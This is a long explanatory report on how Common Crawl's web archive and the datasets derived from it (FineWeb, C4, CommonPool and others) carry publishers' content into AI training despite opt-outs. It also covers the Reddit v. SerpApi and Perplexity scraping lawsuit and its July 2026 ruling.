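Reisner found that the pages were still in the files, and Skrenta explained why Common Crawl leaves them there. Their accounts differ on whether publishers had been led to expect deletion, which depends on what Common Crawl told each of them. The Times, at least, seems to have expected it, since its spokesman said in 2025 that Common Crawl had deleted most of the newspaper's content. A publisher who asks for removal and then gets "no captures" from the search tool would naturally think the pages had been deleted. Common Crawl could have avoided much of this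 confusion by having the tool report that it was withholding the pages at the publisher's request.

Skrenta also denies that CCBot goes "behind paywalls" or uses any method to evade access restrictions. Six months earlier, Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, had told Nayak (2025) that some paywalls "aren't paywalls if you don't execute javascript". Lindahl was answering a question about subscription sites in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, and his answer agrees with Reisner's explanation of how CCBot receives full articles.

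Cookies may have a similar effect. Many newspapers allow a few free articles a month and use cookies to count them. A crawler that never sends cookies can look like a new reader on every visit.

So CCBot can collect a newspaper's subscriber-only articles without bypassing a barrier. Skrenta is probably right that it doesn't break in, but his broader claim that "We do not scrape paywalled material" is hard to defend unless "paywalled" covers only articles that the server itself withholds.

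### Could Common Crawl delete the pages?

In his reply, Skrenta gives two reasons why the old pages remain. He says that Common Crawl cannot edit the files, and that the archive runs to many petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which makes quick deletion complex for a small team. The archive's size would be irrelevant if the files really could not be edited.

Common Crawl could remove a record from a WARC file by writing a new version of the file without it. The later records would then start at different positions, so Common Crawl would have to correct the index too, unless it replaced the record with filler of the same length. Either way, it would also have to remove the article from the matching text and metadata files.

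Removing one article is easy, but removing a whole newspaper is a lot of work because Common Crawl doesn't keep each publisher's pages together. If a newspaper had 50,000 pages scattered at random through the November crawl, they would be in more than 39,000 of the 100,000 WARC files. Common Crawl would have to rewrite all of those files, then do the same for every earlier crawl that contained the newspaper. It could save effort by collecting removal requests and rewriting the files once a year.

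News Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any crawled content "at any time and for any reason". Publishers say that Common Crawl has in some cases blamed the cost of overcoming technical problems, which suggests that deletion is possible.

Immutability is therefore mainly a policy, although there are good reasons for it. Archivists want to be able to show that a file is the one they originally stored, and researchers want to repeat old studies on the same data. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists reproducible research among the organisation's values. Common Crawl could still make exceptions and keep a public record of them, so researchers would know what was missing.

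Deletion would still be only a partial remedy. It would stop new users from getting the article from Common Crawl, which has some value because new developers keep appearing. But it would not remove the article from earlier downloads or from training datasets that others have made from the archive. Common Crawl also put a copy of its April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face as an experiment, so it would have to delete an article from that crawl in two places.

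### The opt-out registry and the publishers' letters

Two months before The Atlantic's investigation, Common Crawl began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received. It calls the list the Opt-Out Registry, or more recently the Opt-Out Ledger. The list names publishers and their domains rather than containing fingerprints of works, which some proposed AI opt-out registries would include.

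Common Crawl said it wanted to alert users of its data who didn't know about the requests. A developer can use the registry to drop every page from those domains, including pages from old crawls. This makes it more useful than a new line in robots.txt, at least with developers who care about the requests. The registry doesn't help with articles that another site has reposted, and developers don't have to check it.

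The News/Media Alliance, which represents newspapers, magazines and digital publishers, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026. Some of its members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, "to no avail". The letter came with a list of sites to add to the registry. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers were behind the letter, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

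The News Media Alliance welcomed Common Crawl's promise to obey robots.txt but called it insufficient, because articles already in the archive still reach AI developers. It asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request and to forbid AI use of the archive in its terms. It also wanted the registry of opted-out sites to include a warning against unauthorised use and publishers' contact details, so that developers could ask for a licence. The Alliance complained that the link to the registry was one of 27 at the bottom of the home page. The registry listed sites whose owners had asked to be excluded from crawls, but it contained no instruction to leave those sites' content alone.

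The letter also objects to the indemnities in Common Crawl's terms, under which users promise to cover Common Crawl's legal costs if their AI systems lead to a claim. The Alliance interprets these terms as an invitation to use the archive for AI. They show at least that Common Crawl expects such use and wants users to bear the risk.

In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, a press release about the letter, the News/Media Alliance asks Common Crawl to "close the backdoor". New terms might deter a large company that worries about lawsuits, but they would do little to stop an anonymous downloader or anyone who already has the files.

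In June, a lawyer for Digital Content Next, another trade group, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting, keeping and sharing members' protected content, and remove what was already there. According to Tobitt, the letter says that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with instructions, then claimed after long delays that the cost of technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. The letter also accuses Common Crawl of marketing its datasets to AI companies while knowing how they would use them.

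Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In his quarterly update that week, he wrote that Common Crawl was still developing the registry with feedback from its users and was taking part in the IETF's work on AI preferences.

Common Crawl acted on part of the Alliance's request. By 9 June the registry had an entry from the Alliance covering more than 900 news sites. Adding an entry is the easiest demand to meet because it requires no change to the stored files. The monthly crawls have continued, most recently in November.

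### Who pays for the archive, and who uses it

Publishers suspect that Common Crawl now serves the AI industry because the industry funds it. Skrenta says that the Elbaz family's trust provided almost all of Common Crawl's money for over fifteen years, and that the donations received since then, including some from AI companies, are a small fraction of what it needs. He adds that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes.

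The tax filings don't fit well with "a small fraction". News Media Alliance calculates that more than 60 per cent of the money donated in 2024 came from donors with direct or close ties to leading generative AI companies or data brokers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation gave over half of that. Grantable, which summarises tax filings, puts Common Crawl's revenue for the year at $1.5 million and its spending at $1.3 million. If nearly all the revenue was donations, the donors on the Alliance's list gave about $900,000, or roughly two-thirds of the spending. The Alliance counts affiliates generously, though, and Skrenta may have meant only the companies' own gifts or included the value of donated services.

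The shift had started by 2023. Cause IQ's *Commoncrawl Foundation* gives that year's revenue as $1,297,813, and Granted AI lists a $500,000 grant from the Elbaz trust, which would be about 39 per cent of that revenue. None of this shows that donors influence removals, and Common Crawl was already refusing to edit its files before the AI companies gave it money. But a large deletion project would be expensive for an organisation that spends $1.3 million a year, and its AI donors have no obvious reason to want one.

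Common Crawl has also encouraged sites to stay in its crawls. In a 2025 blog post, *From SEO to AIO: Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data*, it argued that businesses need to appear in training data if they want AI assistants to mention them. That may be good advice for a plumber or a hotel, but a newspaper that sells its articles has less to gain.

The archive has many uses besides AI training. Researchers have cited it in over 10,000 papers. Common Crawl told a British consultation on copyright and AI that its uses include monitoring misinformation, tracking public health trends and supporting disaster response. It also stressed machine translation. About 43 per cent of the content is in English, and Common Crawl is trying to add more in languages that are underrepresented in large datasets. Few universities could afford to crawl billions of pages themselves, so without a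 shared archive only large companies could do much of this research.

Tori Noble argues in Techdirt that automated access to public pages helps journalists and watchdogs investigate discrimination and find security flaws. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload sites and that publishers' economic worries are understandable, but sees attempts to block crawlers as a threat to the open web.

These arguments are stronger for keeping the archive than for keeping every page in it. A study of how European firms adopt AI doesn't need last week's subscriber-only articles, but a historian of the news might, and Common Crawl can't tell in advance which pages somebody will want. It has no practical way to give historians a page without also giving it to AI companies while anyone can download the files.

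The Mozilla Foundation suggested in 2024 that Common Crawl could require AI developers to disclose when they have used its data. This would tell publishers which developers to approach, though it wouldn't remove any articles. Publishers can already inspect the archive because Common Crawl's files are open. The Times used them to count its 16 million records, which it could not have done with a developer's private crawl.

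## How one crawl becomes many training datasets

Developers seldom train on raw Common Crawl data, because much of it is menus, spam and repeated text. Several groups have cleaned the data and published their versions so that others don't have to repeat the work. Each published version is another copy that Common Crawl doesn't control.

### From a crawl to a training mix

One of the largest of these datasets is FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face turned 96 of Common Crawl's crawls into 15 trillion tokens of text. The company ran experiments to choose the method for each step, but most web datasets go through much the same steps.

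A program first extracts the readable text from each page's code, discarding the menus and any opt-out tag. Another program identifies each page's language. FineWeb keeps pages in English, and a companion dataset, FineWeb-2, covers 1,811 languages. Filters then remove pages that look like spam or keyword lists.

Some datasets go through a stricter filter. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) explains how Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of educational text. A language model rated half a million texts from FineWeb on a scale from 0 to 5. Hugging Face then trained a program that needed less computing power to predict those ratings, ran it over hundreds of millions of other texts and kept those that scored at least 3. Such filters select text by its quality, regardless of what the site owner wants.

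The next step is deduplication, in which software looks for pages with nearly the same text and keeps one of them. This can hide where a text came from. If a forum has reposted a newspaper's article, the software may keep the forum's version. A developer who later removes every page from the newspaper's site will then leave the article in the dataset.

The makers then put the dataset online for anyone to download. Developers often keep their own copies so they can repeat a training run.

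Finally, a developer mixes several datasets. For example, the Swiss public institutions that develop the Apertus family of models publish their whole training recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the text used for the first two stages of training. A dataset called DCLM-Edu supplied 47.5 per cent of it, and a filtered version of FineWeb-2 supplied another 20.1 per cent. Both come indirectly from Common Crawl. For DCLM-Edu, one group filtered Common Crawl into a dataset called DCLM, and Hugging Face then ran FineWeb-Edu's rating program over DCLM.

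These datasets also overlap. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the English web datasets behind the first Apertus models as different, partly overlapping subsets of Common Crawl. An article that disappears from one dataset may therefore still be in another.

Hugging Face has also published the software it used to build FineWeb, so a developer can make a similar dataset without downloading FineWeb. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) applied similar steps to one Common Crawl release and got about 200 billion tokens. Removing an article from FineWeb does not remove it from datasets that people build this way.

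### The main datasets

Google researchers made C4, an early and widely reused dataset, from a single crawl in April 2019. The research group EleutherAI combined web text with books, papers and code in The Pile. RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, contains C4 and text from five other crawls. The makers of the Falcon models published part of their own web dataset, RefinedWeb.

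Image datasets come from the same archive. Their makers search the crawled pages for images with captions in the page's code. LAION, a German non-profit, made LAION-5B this way, and researchers later made CommonPool as raw material for a data-filtering competition.

| Dataset | Released | What it takes from Common Crawl | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | One crawl, April 2019 | About 156 billion tokens |
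| The Pile | 2020 | One of its 22 parts | About 800 gigabytes of text |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | Image links and captions | 5.85 billion pairs |
| RedPajama | 2023 | Five crawls, plus C4 | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | All of its text | 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public |
| CommonPool | 2023 | Image links and captions | 12.8 billion pairs |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 96 crawls at first | 15 trillion tokens, since grown to over 18.5 trillion |
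| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | A selection from FineWeb | 1.3 trillion tokens |

New datasets don't replace the old ones. Someone who downloads C4 today gets web pages as they were in April 2019. Anyone who uses RedPajama gets most of the same pages, even if they never chose to use C4.

### One article from 2019 to 2026

Suppose CCBot saved a local newspaper's article in April 2019. The newspaper disallowed CCBot in its robots.txt in 2023 and deleted the article in 2024. In 2026, a developer downloads FineWeb and finds the article in it. Nobody ignored robots.txt, because CCBot was allowed to crawl the article in 2019.

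*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) points out that Common Crawl enforces opt-outs only when it crawls. But several of the people who handled the article afterwards could have checked the newspaper's current robots.txt.

| Date | Event | What a check of robots.txt would show |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | CCBot saves the article | No refusal |
| 2019 | Google researchers make C4 from that crawl | No refusal |
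| 2023 | The newspaper refuses CCBot | |
| 2024 | Hugging Face makes FineWeb from old crawls | A refusal of CCBot |
| 2024 | The newspaper deletes the article | |
| 2026 | A developer downloads FineWeb | A refusal of CCBot |
| 2026 | The developer mixes FineWeb with other datasets and starts training | A refusal of CCBot |

When C4 was made, there was no refusal to find. By the time Hugging Face made FineWeb, the refusal was a year old. The developer could still find it in 2026, because FineWeb gives the page address and crawl date for each text. Some datasets lack this information. The Pile, for example, records which of its parts a text belongs to but not the web address, so nobody can match its pages to a site's robots.txt without first searching for the text elsewhere. Xu and colleagues say they prefer datasets that keep the original addresses, partly for this reason.

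The deletion in 2024 makes no difference, because FineWeb contains the article's text and the developer never has to contact the newspaper's server. The developer could test every address and drop the dead ones, but pages disappear for many reasons, so a dead link is weak evidence that the owner objects to training.

### Applying refusals to old crawls

The developers of Apertus did make the later check. In January 2025, they fetched robots.txt from the million English and million non-English domains that contribute the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2. If the file blocked any AI crawler on their list, they removed all of that site's text, including text from crawls as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. The largest English dataset shrank from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

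This would have removed the newspaper's article. It would also have removed the pages of a site that had refused only GPTBot, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat a refusal of one AI crawler as a refusal of all of them.

That rule matters because many robots.txt files are inconsistent. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular sites in April 2024 and compared the rules for CCBot with those for 11 AI developers' own crawlers. On 5,880 sites, the file allowed one crawler to access the whole site and barred the other completely. The academic publisher Elsevier was one of 1,583 sites that barred GPTBot but gave CCBot full access.

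Some owners may have intended the conflict, perhaps because they approve of a public archive but not of OpenAI. And 3,341 of the 5,880 conflicts involve PetalBot, the crawler for Huawei's search engine, which a site might block without thinking about AI.

The Apertus filter has an obvious gap because the developers kept a site's pages if they couldn't fetch its robots.txt. If our newspaper had shut down in 2024 and its website had gone offline, the article would have stayed in the training data despite the 2023 refusal. A developer could fix this fairly easily by applying the last robots.txt that Common Crawl archived for the site.

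Eight per cent is also probably too low for popular sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited sites and found that more than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The Apertus figure is a share of all the text, including text from small sites that rarely opt out, and it dates from seven months earlier. But the Apertus team counted refusals of any crawler on its list, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only refusals of Common Crawl.

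Programs can't easily read refusals written in a site's terms of service. Cui and colleagues found 108 sites whose written policies forbid AI training, and FineWeb contained 197,151 pages from 75 of them. Some of these sites had never put the refusal in robots.txt. The design magazine Dwell, for example, banned AI training in its terms, but its robots.txt admitted every crawler, so the Apertus method would have kept its pages too.

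Reposts also get through. Fan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, applied the same kind of filter to FineWeb-Edu and then looked for documents that share a run of 50 words or word fragments with a page from the New York Times. Filtering reduced the share of such documents from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. The filter had removed the Times's own pages, so the remaining matches must have come from other addresses. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that many were republished Times content. A match of this length can also be a long quotation, so the figure doesn't measure how many whole articles remained. Still, most of the documents that overlapped with the Times before filtering seem to have come from other sites.

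Honouring old refusals doesn't seem to have reduced performance much. Fan and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and compared them on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The filtered model averaged 42.8 per cent and the unfiltered one 42.5, which is no real difference. The filtered model did worse on medical knowledge, where a few large publishers supply much of the best text. Both models were small, and a larger one might make more use of rare sources.

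A filter like this works best when a developer trains a model from scratch. Xu and colleagues kept the retroactive rule for Apertus 1.5, but they built the new models by training the old ones further. If a site first refused in the summer of 2025, the new filter could keep its pages out of the additional training data, but the old models had already learned from them.

### Image datasets hold links

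Unlike FineWeb, CommonPool does not include all the content that models train on. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), its makers took the address and caption of each image from Common Crawl, downloaded the images to test and filter them, and then published only the addresses, captions and some metadata. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool has to download the images again from wherever they are stored.

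A deleted image therefore drops out for new users of the dataset. Nearly a quarter of the links in the samples that Lee and colleagues examined no longer worked. If our newspaper had deleted a photograph in 2024, a developer who downloaded CommonPool's images in 2026 would not get it, but one who downloaded them in 2023 would still have it. The newspaper has to delete the image file itself, because taking down only the page may leave the file on the server.

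The link to an image often differs from the address of the page where people see it. The newspaper's page is on its own site, but the photograph may be on a server belonging to Amazon or to a company that specialises in delivering images quickly. CommonPool keeps the image's address but not the page's, so a developer who wants to check whether the publisher permits AI training has no record that the photograph appeared on the newspaper's page.

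The developers of Apertus 1.5 could apply their filter to MINT-1T, a dataset of pages with text and images together, because part of it keeps the page addresses. They reported that they could not filter datasets by site when those datasets included only the image addresses.

They also considered keeping MINT-1T images only from domains in the robots.txt database they had built for FineWeb. This stricter rule would have discarded about 96 per cent of the dataset, whereas removing known refusals discarded about 2 per cent. Most of MINT-1T therefore came from domains whose robots.txt files were not in the database, and the usual opt-out rule counts those domains as permitting use.

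Lee and colleagues looked for signs of refusal in two English-language samples of CommonPool, the larger with 47.7 million working images. They searched captions, text in the pictures and metadata for copyright notices, and found them on 1.22 million images. The full dataset is 100 times as large, so they estimate that it contains about 122 million such images. Nearly all of the notices were in EXIF metadata. The number of copyrighted images must be far higher, because websites often strip metadata and a work has copyright without any notice. But a copyright notice isn't a refusal of AI training, and a photographer who licenses a picture freely may still put their name on it.

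Watermarks are more common. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand and found a watermark on 11 per cent. Software detected them poorly, partly because it mistook other text in images for watermarks. One detector that was right 97 per cent of the time on a standard test set found only about half the watermarks in the CommonPool sample, and more than half of the images it flagged had no watermark. Developers couldn't yet rely on such tools to exclude watermarked images.

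The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supply the most images. Domains whose terms forbid scraping supply about 60 per cent of those images. However, the researchers had only the image addresses, and roughly 46 per cent of these images are hosted by companies that store or deliver content for others. Amazon's terms, for example, don't show what a newspaper that rents space from Amazon would allow. The 60 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people who download CommonPool break the hosts' rules, but weaker evidence of what the images' owners want.

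Lee and colleagues' table shows that 353,324 images in their sample were on servers whose robots.txt mentions CCBot. For 313,920 of those images, the file blocks CCBot completely. Their text mistakenly describes the 353,000 as a count of robots.txt files, but they fetched only 81,273 usable files for that sample.

Lee and colleagues suggest that images from these servers got into a dataset made from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, because the owners refused CCBot only after it had archived their pages, as in the newspaper example. That is probably part of the explanation, but CCBot may not have needed to visit the image's server at all. It follows the newspaper's robots.txt when it reads the newspaper's page, and that page contains the link to the photograph. A server that had always refused CCBot could therefore still have its images listed in CommonPool.

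The image server can still refuse when someone downloads the picture. But Lee and colleagues explain that people who download CommonPool don't identify themselves as any known AI crawler by default, so a rule against GPTBot or CCBot doesn't apply to them. By July 2025 CommonPool had over two million downloads. The server's owner would see requests from many unfamiliar visitors, with nothing to show that they were following a list of links.

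### What developers disclose

The New York Times's figure of 60 per cent for Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training comes from OpenAI's paper, in which the company was unusually open about its sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share at over 80 per cent, and both figures can be right. OpenAI's paper lists 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl out of 499 billion, or 82 per cent of the available text. But OpenAI sampled its smaller, better sources more often during training, which reduced Common Crawl's share of the training to 60 per cent.

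No comparable figure is available for OpenAI's or Anthropic's current models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries show that Common Crawl is still in use. OpenAI lists it as a source for GPT-6 Astra, as it did for GPT-5.2, and describes its other public datasets only in general terms. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with unnamed datasets from platforms such as GitHub.

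A publisher can't do much with this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers say they use Common Crawl but not which crawls. None listed the websites that its own crawlers had visited. Our newspaper's article was in the April 2019 crawl, so a developer that lists "Common Crawl" may have trained a model on the article or may never have had it. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and 46 more models that appear to need one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness and Apertus an A+.

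Developers also obtain data that never passes through a public archive. Anthropic says that its crawler respects robots.txt and that it also trains on third-party datasets, some of which it buys. A site owner can check server logs for visits from Anthropic's crawler, but the logs won't show what a third party has sold.

### Why memorised text doesn't reveal its route

Developers disclose so little about their training data that researchers have tried to work out what it contains by examining the models. A model sometimes memorises part of its training data and can reproduce it almost word for word. If a model can reproduce a sentence from a site that refuses the developer's crawler, that sentence was probably somewhere in its training data.

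Cui and colleagues tested this with 2,622 sentences from sites that refuse several AI developers. They searched Google for each sentence and left out those that also appeared elsewhere. They then gave a model one sentence from an article, asked it for the next one, and counted the answer as memorised if it was nearly identical to the original.

Their introduction reports 382 memorised sentences for four closed models, including GPT-4o-mini, and 93 for three open ones. Their results section gives 382 and 83, but the figures for individual models add up to 305 and 83. These totals count a sentence once for each model that reproduces it. Each closed model had 1,796 sentences to complete, so even using the higher total of 382, the closed models succeeded in only about 5 per cent of attempts.

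The test gave the closed models a list of the words the next sentence had to contain, and a capable model can sometimes put such a list in the right order without having seen the sentence. Cui and colleagues checked for false alarms and found none, but they ran that check on an open model, OPT. I trust the direction of the result more than the count. Some examples are hard to explain by chance, such as an answer from Claude 3 Haiku that reproduced a stray formatting tag from a Pennsylvania news site.

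Even proof that a model had memorised a text wouldn't show how the developer got it. The test sentences all date from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot until that August. OpenAI could have collected them itself before any site had a way to refuse GPTBot by name, or taken them from Common Crawl or a dataset like C4. Cui and colleagues add that a publisher may have licensed its articles, or a data company may have crawled and resold them. The sentences could also have come from a repost that has since disappeared from Google. The model would learn the same words in each case, so its answer wouldn't identify which copy they came from.

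A publisher could learn more by sending each crawler a slightly different version of an article. If a model later reproduced a phrase that only CCBot had received, the text must have come through Common Crawl or something made from it. But the publisher would have to plan this before publication, so it would not work for an article already published in 2019.

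## Scraping services, search indexes and data brokers that sell copies

Reddit ran a simpler version of this test in 2025 by creating a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, according to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), the "answer engine" of the AI company Perplexity could repeat its contents. Reddit's robots.txt disallows every crawler Reddit hasn't approved, and Perplexity has no licence from Reddit. Reddit concluded that someone had copied the post from Google's search results, and sued Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping services.

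A site owner who wants a page to appear in Google has to let Google copy it. Google then shows part of the page to anyone who searches, and a scraper can collect that part from the search results. Because the scraper's request goes to Google and not to the site, it doesn't appear in the owner's server logs and the owner can't block it.

### What the sellers offer

Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, rents out proxies. A proxy is a computer that passes on a customer's requests, so they reach the website from the proxy's address instead of the customer's. The customer chooses which pages to fetch and keeps whatever comes back.

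SerpApi, a Texas company, also fetches data for its customers, running their search queries on Google disguised as ordinary users' searches. It returns the results in a form that software can read easily, including the snippet, the short extract that Google shows with each link. Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, sells similar results from an index it built by crawling the web itself.

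Data brokers sell copies they have already stored. Webz.io sells feeds of news articles, blog posts and forum discussions, with an archive that goes back to 2008. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells proxies and scraped search results, and also sells finished datasets, such as company profiles from LinkedIn and product listings from Amazon. In 2025 these datasets started at about $250 for 100,000 records.

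| What the customer buys | Who visits the original site | Main use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies or a scraping tool | The customer, through the seller's machines | Training or retrieval |
| Scraped search results | Only the search engine | Mostly retrieval |
| Access to a search index | The search engine that sells the access | Mostly retrieval |
| Stored feeds and datasets | The broker, sometimes years before the sale | Training, and tracking news or prices |

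A broker's customer gets a copy of the page without contacting the site, so the site can't try to recognise and block them as it can with a customer who comes through a proxy. The customer can get the copy even if the site has since refused all crawlers or gone offline.

Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) puts SerpApi's price at about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches. Google charges $5 but allows at most 10,000 queries a day, accepts no new customers and will close the service on 1 January 2027, though it offers a fuller service to selected partners. SerpApi's customers therefore pay extra for a volume that Google won't sell them. Brave charged $5 to $9 per 1,000 queries for AI use in 2025.

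These prices suit retrieval, where a system needs a few relevant extracts for each question, but they make search results an expensive source of training text. If each search returns ten 30-word snippets, 1,000 searches produce 300,000 words. A billion words of these disconnected snippets would cost $30,000 at SerpApi's lowest rate, while Common Crawl provides whole pages for free. Still, SerpApi advertises its results for training language models, and a developer might well pay for text about a narrow subject or text newer than the latest crawl.

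Many of the customers aren't AI developers. SerpApi's website has listed KPMG, Morgan Stanley, Shopify and the United Nations, according to Reddit, and Novaknown also names Nvidia, Uber and Adobe. Reddit's complaint cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor used SerpApi. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor's developer is a defendant in Reddit's suit or in Google's similar suit, and OpenAI has a licence from Reddit.

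### What Reddit alleges

Reddit filed its suit in federal court in Manhattan on 22 October 2025. The defendants were Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, a proxy seller that Reddit describes as a former Russian botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

Reddit's users own what they post and give Reddit a licence to use it. Reddit sells AI companies access to the posts on terms meant to protect its users' privacy. Novaknown cites a report that Google pays about $60 million a year. Companies without a deal face limits on how many pages they can request and tests that are hard for a program to pass. Reddit says the defendants avoided these restrictions by getting the posts from Google instead.

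In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which tries to distinguish people from programs before showing search results. Reddit alleges that the three sellers got past it by making their programs look like people. SerpApi and Oxylabs have advertised their ability to get round Google's restrictions, so this part of the complaint is based partly on their own marketing.

Reddit used a subpoena to get figures from Google on how many search result pages containing Reddit content each seller opened by automated means from 1 to 13 July 2025.

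| Seller | 1–6 July | 7–13 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SerpApi | 784,006,306 | 1,057,744,585 | 1,841,750,891 |
| Oxylabs | 333,022,219 | 448,235,070 | 781,257,289 |
| AWMProxy | 217,954,929 | 264,232,011 | 482,186,940 |

Reddit describes this as "almost three billion" pages, but the figures add up to about 3.1 billion. A page counts if it contains any Reddit text, link, image or video, and one popular thread can appear in the results for thousands of searches, so the total is not the number of posts taken. A company that checks its website's Google ranking every day would add to the total even if it wanted nothing from Reddit.

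SerpApi may also have sold far fewer pages than it opened. At the advertised price of $9 per 1,000, its 1.84 billion pages would have brought in about $16.6 million in 13 days, but Novaknown puts its revenue at "a few million dollars", presumably per year. Large customers probably pay much less than the advertised price. SerpApi also has a feature that sends several requests at once and discards the bad responses, so Google may have counted several pages for each search SerpApi sold. The figures are good evidence of scraping on a huge scale, but not of how much Reddit content reached AI companies.

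The test post is better evidence of that, at least for Perplexity. If Google alone could reach the post, Perplexity's copy must have come from Google somehow. The test doesn't show which seller was involved, and Reddit says only that Perplexity "and/or" the other defendants scraped the results. Reddit relies on SerpApi's customer list to link SerpApi to Perplexity. The test also concerns only retrieval and doesn't suggest that anyone trained a model on the post.

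In May 2024, Reddit told Perplexity to stop using its content, regardless of how Perplexity obtained it. Perplexity replied that it did not train models on Reddit content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Reddit says Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. Some of that increase could be due to Perplexity's own growth, but the citations didn't stop. Perplexity could have kept both promises, because buying Google's results involves neither training a model nor crawling Reddit.

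### The defences

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity told the court Reddit couldn't hold it liable for merely buying scraped data, and that a "remarkable" number of steps lay between it and the alleged misconduct. Perplexity also denied that Reddit had identified any protective measure the law covers.

Reddit amended its complaint in February 2026, and SerpApi asked the court to dismiss the new version in March. It argued, among other things, that the two companies do not compete and that federal copyright law overrides some of Reddit's state-law claims. In a press release about the motion, SerpApi (2026) quotes its founder, Julien Khaleghy, who wrote that people had posted on Reddit "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their posts.

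Khaleghy has a point that Reddit's users wrote the posts, but it doesn't help SerpApi much, because they didn't give SerpApi permission either. They may care about what happens to their posts even if they never expected to be paid.

### The ruling of July 2026

Reddit's main claims rely on section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids selling tools for doing so. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, which helps Reddit because its users own the copyright in most of the posts.

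On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Reddit therefore hasn't yet had to prove that SerpApi scraped anything or that Perplexity bought it.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), SerpApi argued that snippets are too short for copyright. The judge said that the rule against protecting short text applies to names, titles and slogans of a few words, and that some multi-sentence extracts from Reddit could plausibly be creative enough for copyright.

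The defendants also said that SearchGuard can't "control access" to text that any human visitor may read. That argument would have put nearly all publicly accessible content outside the law. The judge rejected it, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open for a home's residents but not for other visitors. On this view, the law can protect a website's barrier against programs even if anyone may read the site.

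The judge then considered whether the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, as the law requires. Reddit's users had given Reddit rights under its user agreement, and Reddit's contract with Google required Google to protect the content from unauthorised access. The judge thought this was enough, since owners need only approve such protection in general, not SearchGuard by name.

Perplexity's defence that it was only a buyer also failed, at least for now. Reddit had alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran the queries itself through SerpApi's tool. If so, Perplexity was using a tool supplied by SerpApi to get round SearchGuard. This reasoning might not apply to a company that buys a finished dataset from a broker, because that company neither uses nor supplies such a tool.

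The judge accepted that SerpApi's service had plausibly cost Reddit money by removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. It had also plausibly damaged Reddit's reputation, because Reddit lets people delete what they've written and scraping defeats that. The judge noted that users rely on deletion when they discuss subjects such as addiction, fertility and mental health.

The judge dismissed Reddit's claim about tools for getting round limits on copying, because SearchGuard controls who gets in but not what they do with the text afterwards. He also dismissed the state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which he considered copyright claims under another name. He let a claim that the defendants conspired to break the DMCA proceed.

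### Google's own case against SerpApi

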